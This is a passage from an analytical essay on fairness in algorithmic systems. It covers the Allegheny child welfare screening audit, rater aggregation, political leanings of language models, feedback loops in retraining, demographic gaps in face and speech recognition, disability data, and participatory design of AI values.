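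The ACLU gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the whole household gets the high-risk label because of the oldest child's score. Larger families are more likely to get this label, since one high-scoring child is enough. The scores are set so that about 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of including at least one such child. Siblings' scores are probably similar, so the real figure should be lower.

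The auditors applied a 2021 version of the tool to referrals made between 2010 and 2014. It would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Similar shares of children in each racial group received each individual score, except 1 and 20. Family size did not account for the gap between households, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children. Following the county's practice, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records described at least one person in the referral as Black.

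The designers reported considerable debate about how to present the scores, so this choice was more deliberate than the cut-offs for variables. The norm behind it is also defensible. County policy already required staff to assess every child in a report, and a worker who saw only the youngest child's score of 5 might overlook danger to the eldest. But showing all three scores would have served that purpose too. Reducing them to one number was a convenience, and more of the resulting harm would have fallen on Black families.

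### Behavioural health records

The version the ACLU audited used three variables from public mental health and addiction services: whether the child had ever used these services, whether the alleged perpetrator had, and how long ago a parent last had. The auditors found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had, which could move a household from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18.

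This data does not record therapy that parents pay for privately. Two parents with the same disability could therefore get different scores if only one of them relied on public services. The tool also used variables that a family can never change, such as whether anyone had ever been in the county jail. That variable flagged 65% of Black households and 40% of others.

These variables added very little accuracy. When the auditors retrained the model without behavioural health data, its AUC fell by less than 0.01. It fell from 0.739 to 0.737 when they removed every variable that recorded whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for benefits. The county had left race out because including it did not improve accuracy much. By the same standard, the county would have had little reason to keep these variables.

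The county had a different standard for them, which was to base decisions on as much information as possible. This norm seems to belong to the institution more than to the programmers. The county already had an unusually large store of linked records and had asked for proposals that would make better use of them.

*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which worked on the audit, reports that the US Department of Justice had become concerned about the tool's effect on disabled parents. HRDAG also lists race among the tool's inputs. The county denies that race is an input but accepts that other inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with it.

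### What staff did with the scores

A norm built into a score affects families only if staff act on the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares what Allegheny's staff decided with what the first version of the algorithm would have decided alone, if every score of 15 or more had led to an investigation.

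| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Decisions by staff who used the tool had a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, and a slightly smaller one than staff decisions had before the tool. The tool's 20-point gap depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 15 gives one of the largest gaps, but the tool alone had a larger gap than staff at every threshold the researchers tried. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

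The county's main defence is that the tool has made decisions fairer. Its 2024 review cites a study by Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had helped design the tool. In the review, the county also argues that staff without the tool used the records poorly, since they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

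The county also commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford to evaluate the tool. Their later results appear in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, which compares about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations, by 92% for cases opened for services and by 100% for removals from home within six months. The county marks only the change in opened cases as statistically significant. The later period included the first year of the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies in the meantime.

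The evaluation and the ACLU's audit can both be right, because the evaluators adjusted for risk scores. Suppose staff investigated every household with the high-risk label and no others. Black and white households with the same label would be treated identically, so the adjusted gap would be zero. The county would still investigate 33% of Black households and 20% of others, according to the auditors' figures. A tool can lead staff to treat households with equal scores more equally without correcting any unfairness in the scores.

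Staff often disregarded the scores. While the first version was in use, only 61% of the referrals marked for mandatory investigation were investigated. The county says this was partly because some reports involved older children whose circumstances did not feel like abuse or neglect to hotline staff. Staff were applying a different norm from the designers, who were concerned with long-term risk. When a fault caused some wrong scores to be displayed, staff decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the wrong ones.

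Wildeman (2026) found similar behaviour in transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they were unlikely to change their decision to match it, and they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and did not account for context. They did not object to algorithms in principle, which suggests that a tool they found more convincing might influence them more.

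The tool still appears to be in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the model was trained to predict foster placement, so a parent who relied on that description would not know that the score predicts a decision by the authorities.

### Raters and the majority vote

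When a system learns to judge text from people's ratings, the raters' norms may matter more than the engineers'. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked raters with varied politics and backgrounds how toxic various online posts were. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on these ratings would differ depending on which raters supplied them, even if the engineer had no views on the subject.

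Lora Aroyo and colleagues published the DICES dataset in 2023 so that researchers could study such differences. They asked large and varied groups of people to judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. More than 100 Americans rated each of 350 conversations, and raters in the United States and India judged another 990. With that many ratings, a researcher can check whether disagreement about a conversation is related to age, ethnicity or country. Three or five ratings per conversation would be much cheaper to collect but too few to show this.

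Developers who collect only a few ratings often keep the majority's answer, which can leave a small group's view out of the labels even if no one involved is prejudiced. Suppose a remark insults a religious minority and only its members, who make up 10% of raters, recognise the insult. With three random raters, the label records the insult only if at least two are members, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five raters, the probability falls to 0.9%. Paying for more ratings makes the minority's view rarer in the labels, although its share of raters has not changed.

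Developers can also avoid taking a majority vote. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a single model to predict each rater's answers separately, as jury learning also does. Across seven tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels, and its uncertainty matched disagreement among raters more closely. Developers could therefore keep the minority's judgments without a general loss of accuracy, if they record who gave each rating.

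### Whose opinions language models express

A language model learns from text by millions of people before raters and company staff adjust it, so the opinions in its answers could come from any of them. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models trained only on text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. Those also trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Few models reflected the views of widowed people or people over 65.

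All nine models are now obsolete, but the difference between the two kinds still suggests that later training adds norms that the text did not supply. More recent models also favour some values over others, and not only the secular ones that Zhang and colleagues found. In 2025, Sean Westwood and colleagues asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers on 30 political topics. Respondents thought that nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats tended to agree. Respondents perceived less slant when the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

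When competing companies' models lean the same way, the cause could be similar staff, raters or text, and opinion surveys cannot separate these causes. Differences between companies are more useful. In 2024, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe controversial political figures, then assessed how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts, as one would expect if makers' norms influenced their models. But the same model also gave different assessments in English and Chinese. Because its maker was the same in both cases, the text available in each language probably explains much of that difference.

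Companies that publish their values are deliberately trying to transfer norms. Training can install a narrow preference, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiment on cultural disagreements. A whole character seems harder to transfer. In an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

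A company could therefore train a chatbot to respect disabled people, see it do so in conversation, and still find that a program it writes to rank job applicants doesn't take them into account. In situations the training didn't cover, the model would probably follow the norms it had absorbed from its text and raters, and the company never chose most of those norms.

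## Does a system fitted to the majority fail everyone else?

A system can serve some people badly even if nobody who built it, or who wrote or rated its training text, thought less of them. Training reduces the total error over everyone in the data, so it tends to favour the largest group. How much this harms everyone else depends largely on whether the system can treat different people differently.

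The signal at the crossing has only one green time, so it can't match what both fast and slow walkers need. If 95 people need 10 seconds and five need 30, a town that minimises squared error sets the green time to the average of 11 seconds, which leaves the five slow walkers 19 seconds short. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions doesn't change this, because the average is (950 × 10 + 50 × 30) ÷ 1,000, which is still 11 seconds.

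Suppose three of the original five slow walkers give up and stop using the crossing. The next survey includes 95 fast walkers and two slow ones, so the best time falls to (95 × 10 + 2 × 30) ÷ 97, or about 10.4 seconds. This makes the crossing worse for the two slow walkers who remain, but the average squared error falls from 19 to about 8 because most of the people the crossing served worst are missing from the new data.

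A sensor that detects who needs longer removes the conflict, since the town can then give most people 10 seconds and the rest 30. More data on slow walkers also becomes useful. If the times they need have a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the average of five records has a standard error of about 2.7 seconds (6 ÷ √5), and fifty records reduce that to about 0.8.

But the sensor has to recognise everyone who needs more time. Suppose it detects walking frames, which four of the five use. The fifth walks slowly because of a heart condition, so the signal groups her with the fast walkers. The best time for that group is (95 × 10 + 30) ÷ 96, or about 10.2 seconds, which is less than the 11 seconds she had before the town installed the sensor.

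### When badly served people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when a group's departure feeds on itself. In their model, a developer retrains a system each round on whoever still uses it. The size of group *k* in the next round is

*n*ₖ × *s*(*L*ₖ) + *b*ₖ,

where *n*ₖ is its present size, *b*ₖ is the number of new users who join it, and *s*(*L*ₖ) is the share of present users who stay. That share falls as the group's average loss *L*ₖ rises.

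Ordinary training can provably be unstable even when it starts out perfectly fair. Suppose half the users want a setting of −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared error, and the share who stay each round is e to the power of minus the loss. A setting of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1, so 37% of each group stay, and new users, split equally between the groups, replace the rest. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting moves towards its preference and more of its members stay. Its surplus then grows by about 10% a round at first (the factor is 3 ÷ e), and the setting ends up at the larger group's preference.

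Minimizing absolute error is worse, because even the slightest majority immediately moves the setting all the way to its own preference. No pattern of users staying or leaving can prevent this.

In a simulation, two groups of 1,000 users each started with a classifier that was accurate for both. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared. Neither group was a minority at the start, so a developer who checked for fairness only at launch would have found nothing wrong.

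The result depends on people being able to leave, which someone claiming welfare benefits can't do. People who can't leave stay in the data, which prevents this spiral but doesn't improve the bad service they get.

Their remedy is the version of the worst-group rule that needs no list of groups. The developer can choose a cut-off η instead of a share of people to protect, ignore every loss below η, and minimise the average of the squared excess above it. At the crossing, suppose a person's loss is the number of seconds by which the light misses the time they need. The best time is then 11 + 0.9η seconds for any η from 0 to 10, so it rises from 11 seconds when η is 0 to 15.5 when η is 5 and 20 when η is 10.

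Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using software that suggests the next word as they type. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, in mixtures that ranged from 10% to 90% African American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets in either that dialect or standard American English. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English.

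This is encouraging, though the researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers were not necessarily typing in their own dialect. The long-term effects were also simulated from what workers said they would do. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination. They also warn that false records planted by an attacker can look just like data from a minority.

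### Faces

The best-known measurements of such gaps come from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports that the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

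Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had seen the results. New versions from all three had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) treats the follow-up as evidence that publishing separate results for each group can lead companies to improve their products. It also suggests that much of the original gap was avoidable, since the companies reduced it so quickly once they had a reason to.

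Other products still have large gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. Two of them, InsightFace and DeepFace, did worst on Black women, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5%, where random guessing would get 50%. The third, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race. Its makers trained it on photographs balanced across seven racial groups, which probably helped, although the programs also differ in other ways.

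A gap can also depend on details of the test. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on tightly cropped photographs, one model was 13.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, while another was 23.3 points less accurate for women. The second model's gap shrank to 0.1 points when the photographs showed more of the surroundings.

More training photographs would not help a program classify non-binary people correctly if its only possible answers are "man" and "woman". *Fairness through Feedback* describes a 2019 study by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, who found that commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all.

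Mistakes matter more when the police use the software. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month to compare pictures of suspects with custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested their software for the government, and the results became public in December 2025. The false positive rate is the share of searches that wrongly suggest someone when the person sought is not in the database. At a lower setting, it was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, a gap that an audit by race alone would have missed.

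The police could have had less biased software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions had significantly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The bias therefore persisted partly because the forces wanted more leads, even if more of them were false. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought an algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between groups also remain in the US standards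 agency's latest tests of face matching, so the problem extends beyond old British software.

### Speech

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers made roughly twice as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer or widely used models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading aloud, and all nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. Differences in vocabulary could not explain the results, because everyone read from the same set of sentences.

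The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 got 10.2% wrong for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. Whisper would be the better choice under a rule that requires equal performance. Under the worst-group rule, Qwen would be better because it makes fewer errors for Black speakers, even though white speakers gain far more from it.

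A larger model can also be worse for a minority. The medium-sized version of Whisper got 13.2% of words wrong on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, and the large one got 19% wrong. About half of the large model's errors were words that nobody had said. In one case, the model transcribed advice to grow sea monkeys as advice to go and see what happens.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that five speech recognisers got between 28.5% and 56.4% of words wrong in conversational African American English. Conversation is harder to recognise than reading aloud. The smallest model did best, which the paper links to that model's much larger and more varied training data.

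The gaps are much wider for disabled people. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on eight people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. The leading services got 1% to 2% of words wrong for people with mild dysarthria. The error rate was between 18% and 32% for moderate dysarthria, and above 51% on every service for severe dysarthria. Within the severe group, average error ranged from 49% for one person to 78% for another. The exact figures are unreliable with only eight speakers, but the pattern is too strong to dismiss.

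Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) note in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* that until 2023 the largest suitable public collection of dysarthric speech in English had only 16 speakers. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest speech recognition error rates fell by a factor of three for people with dysarthria and by a factor of five for everyone else, so the technology improved for people with dysarthria, but they fell further behind in relative terms.

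The Speech Accessibility Project then recorded over 400 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, stroke or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Zheng and colleagues invited teams to train models on most of these recordings, then tested the models on speakers who were not in the training data. The best team's model got 8.11% of words wrong, compared with 17.82% for the best public model without such training. About three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's, but the top five teams improved more for people with ALS, possibly because the ALS speakers in the test sounded more alike. If so, variety within a group may matter as much as its size.

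A second challenge used about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors an ordinary recogniser made on their speech. They then measured another recogniser's errors on sentences it had not seen, before and after training it on disabled people's speech.

| Ordinary recogniser's error rate for the speaker | Characters wrong before training | Characters wrong after training | Share of errors removed |
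|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The speakers with the greatest need gained the most from more data, which is strong evidence that it can help outliers. But almost a third of the characters in transcripts of the people hardest to understand were still wrong, 16 times the error rate for those easiest to understand, and such transcripts may be of little use. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes with no effect on the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

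### A wheelchair moving backwards

Treviranus, however, reports that in 2015 she tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She gave them the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models produced the same decision with greater confidence, because they had learned from the new data that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

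This is her own account, and she has published no data with it. She doesn't name the models or say how many trials she ran, so nobody can check how large the change in confidence was. Drawing conclusions about today's vehicles from it would be unwise.

The mechanism she describes is plausible, though. Suppose a model starts with no built-in assumption about which way wheelchairs move, and has been trained on *n* of them, all going forwards. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next one will also go forwards at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 92% after 10 wheelchairs and 99.9% after 1,000. The extra data makes the model more accurate for wheelchair users in general, but it also raises the probability the model gives to its wrong prediction about her.

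The car need not drive on just because its model is confident. If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.01%. After 1,000 wheelchairs, the model still gives a 0.1% chance that the next one will move backwards, which is ten times the threshold. The car could also track how Treviranus's friend is moving instead of relying on how people in wheelchairs usually move. She needed developers to put more weight on a rare disaster or to build a model that tracked her more closely, and more recordings of other people in wheelchairs would have provided neither.

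### Whether to collect more data about disabled people

In *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues more broadly against relying on more data. Human rights law, like the social model, locates disability partly in a person's surroundings. A database usually records only the impairment, often through health data, and leaves out barriers such as steps. She also argues that disabled people vary so much that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some groups.

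Duell-Piening also objects that disclosure can harm people. Linked records may identify those with rare combinations of characteristics. Researchers have also shown that it is sometimes possible to extract personal data from a trained model, and unusual records may be most at risk. An organisation may also require people to reveal a disability before it provides an essential service, which leaves them little choice. She doubts that EU rules should encourage more collection of such data when the evidence that it corrects bias is poor.

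The speech results count against her last point. Training on disabled people's recordings cut errors by more than half in the first challenge, and the University of Illinois recruited the speakers with the help of patient organisations, so nobody had to give a recording to get a service. But the speakers all had one of five conditions, and someone with a different condition would benefit only if their speech resembled the recorded speakers'.

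Her argument is stronger for systems that judge people than for those that transcribe their speech. A speech recogniser can learn from the sound of a voice without knowing the speaker's diagnosis, and the speaker can easily tell when it has made a mistake. A lender or employer would have to ask for facts that people may have good reason to hide, and an applicant wouldn't know whether the system had interpreted those facts correctly.

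Withholding data has a drawback too, because without it nobody can show that a system treats a group badly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that many gaps auditors find in small groups are noise, and that below a certain size a group has too few members for an audit to detect unfairness. Suppose a system fails 10% of people in general and 20% of those with a particular disability. An audit of 20 people with that disability would find four failures on average. But a system that failed them at the general 10% rate would still produce four or more failures 13% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of unfairness. With 40 failures among 200 people, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

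The evidence therefore supports collecting more data where a group is large enough to study, its members are willing to contribute, and the system can respond to differences between them. For other cases, Duell-Piening mentions the researcher Mike Wald's proposal to adapt systems to individuals instead of sorting people into classes. Speech recognition offers some early support for this. Nguyen and colleagues' model got 0.75% of characters wrong when people repeated sentences they had recorded for its training, compared with 5.02% when the same people said new ones. Nguyen's team regards the value of personal recordings as a hypothesis, because the model made fewer errors on familiar sentences whoever said them.

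### Letting people describe themselves

Personal adaptation is harder for a system that grants loans or university places, because it has to compare people with one another. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes that such systems start from people's own descriptions of themselves. A student might mention that her grades fell while she was caring for her father, a fact that standard forms have no field for.

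In this method, designers first ask each person in the training group, or someone who knows them well, which of their characteristics matter for the decision, and measure how much the answers differ. They keep only the characteristics that enough people mention, and set the cut-off by comparing the system's accuracy with its *coverage*, the share of a person's own list that the system takes into account. Before using the system, they publish what they left out and which groups have the lowest coverage. They then tell each new person how well the system represents them, and can send poorly represented people to a human decision-maker. This would give people a specific ground for contesting a decision, even if they belong to no protected group.

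Elstner and Potthast have tried the method only on invented data. They generated 400 people in four groups, with 570 possible characteristics, and kept the characteristics that at least 2% of people mentioned. Accuracy rose from 68.8% with nearly all the characteristics to 71.7% with the common ones. Average coverage was 93.5% in the largest group, which made up about 60% of the population, and 70.8% in the smallest, which made up about 5%. The system kept only one of the 300 characteristics designed to be rare and personal.

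As Elstner and Potthast acknowledge, the method detects a bad fit but does not correct it. Of 100 new people, 79 mentioned at least one characteristic that nobody in the training group had mentioned. The system represented two people poorly, both from the smallest group. It used 20 of the 29 characteristics that one of them had listed, and the method marked this person for human review.

People also differ in how well they can describe themselves. A confident applicant with a good adviser will probably give a fuller list than someone with an intellectual disability. An applicant who expects a human to be more lenient could also add odd details to lower their coverage. The lists would contain much of the sensitive information that worries Duell-Piening, although people would at least choose what to include.

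Even a complete description helps only if the system can use it. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment that gave speech models either correct or false clinical details about a speaker. Whether the details were correct had no meaningful effect on one model's accuracy and only a small effect on another's.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Elstner and Potthast's data, the group with the highest coverage (93.9%) had the lowest accuracy (63.3%), while a group with 88% coverage had the highest accuracy (81.4%). Before a bank sends people to human review because of low coverage, it should use past cases to check whether its system makes more mistakes about them.

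## Does giving people a say change what is built?

People can help design a system as well as describe themselves to it. Design justice, pluralism and counting everyone's preferences all rely on people taking part, and assume that this changes what is built. It might not, if the organisers ignore what people tell them or if the participants want what the designers had already planned.

### Voting on food deliveries

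412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers can't use before it expires. Its dispatchers choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and volunteers drive it there. A fifth of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so somebody had to weigh need against distance. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved decide how to weigh them.

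The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers answered volunteers in the order they replied, while trying to keep the groups varied. The participants were staff, employees of recipient organisations, drivers and donors. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these people know little about how the deliveries work, and the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests.

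Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in eight factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. A program used the answers to build a model of that person's judgments. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules. For each new donation, all the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

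The researchers also asked how many votes each group should have. All but one participant wanted unequal votes, so the researchers averaged the proposals and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of all votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
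| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

The participants decided how to share out power, and they gave nearly half of it to the institution, mainly because its staff know the whole operation. One member of staff had as much influence as five recipient organisations.

*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the combined models on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median drive would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so helping poorer areas would not have required longer drives.

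It is less clear how much of this came from participation. The dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently dealt with, and any program that kept track of all 380 would have corrected that. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly. Comparing the results with those of the three staff models alone would be more informative, but the researchers did not report that test. Staff gave much more weight than the other groups to travel time and the date of the last donation, so their models would probably have made different choices.

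The participants' models corrected some of the staff's beliefs. Staff had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives, but found that some cared just as much about the recipients' needs. Staff also learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger or mid-sized organisations. Only the first discovery required consulting anyone outside the staff.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

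Companies usually write their chatbots' values themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked members of the public to write them instead. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race, and they excluded people who had never come across generative AI.

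Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127, and the researchers removed those that were duplicated, incomprehensible, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. The researchers then turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, meaning a list of short principles for training a model.

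Huang and colleagues ran a much better controlled test than the one in Pittsburgh. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and one of its principles favoured answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's version discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility.

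The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large difference for disability. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The bias test checks whether a model relies on a stereotype when a question doesn't give enough information for an answer. A model could do well on it and still describe a chart in a way that is useless to a blind person.

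The disability principle may have caused the improvement, but the experiment can't show this, because the two constitutions also differed in many other ways. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. A year later, according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

The exercise affected a commercial product. According to its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. About a thousand people, most of them presumably not disabled, had supplied a principle missing from the company's own list. An accessibility specialist could probably have suggested it quickly, but it seems that nobody had asked one or acted on the advice. Anthropic also decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

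### Whether a consensus rule drops minority statements

To choose statements for the constitution, the researchers used software that sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

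The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

This rule protects a large minority well. A statement fails if fewer than 72.3% of the smaller group agree with it, even if everyone in the larger group does. But a very small minority has almost no protection, because the software does not identify it as a group. Suppose ten participants in the smaller group of 386 have had an eating disorder, and all ten object to a statement that chatbots should give direct diet advice. If everyone else agrees, the statement scores 376 ÷ 386, or 0.97, and easily passes. Most of the ten might not have seen the statement, since the average participant voted on only 34.

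Statements about rare needs are also at a disadvantage because a "pass" does not count as agreement. A proposal might, for example, say how chatbots should lay out tables for screen readers, the programs that read text aloud to blind people. If 60% of each group agree, 35% pass because they know nothing about the subject and 5% disagree, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That score would keep the proposal out of the constitution, although only 5% of people opposed it. The general disability principle succeeded because people who did not need it could still understand and support it.

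*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly objects that the process is a kind of majority rule whose principles also govern people who disagreed with them. Any single constitution governs people who disagree with it, including one that a company writes. The public version at least makes it possible to count how many people disagreed.

OpenAI gave participants less control over the rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. They each saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches their views, because the AI model had already learned from human preferences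 and may have relied on them to interpret the document.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views.

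OpenAI later released the criteria that participants had written or rated. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a full set of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a condensed set with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that the condensed set "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set included a criterion that the answer should give relevant Islamic context, but the condensed set left it out.

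In a follow-up study, the condensed criteria matched the participants' overall ranking of answers in 76% of comparisons, and the full set did so in 75%. Leaving out the less popular criteria therefore did not reduce agreement with the overall ranking. But that ranking is an average of everyone's rankings, so a loss that mattered only to a few people would barely change the level of agreement. A developer who relied on this measure could drop every minority request and see no decline in the results.

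Criteria rated by only a few people count for more under the scoring method for the full set. This method multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people gets only twice the weight of one rated by a single person. OpenAI's researchers could therefore keep unusual requests in the calculation, but some criteria then conflicted, and no answer could fully satisfy them all.

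### Amsterdam's welfare council

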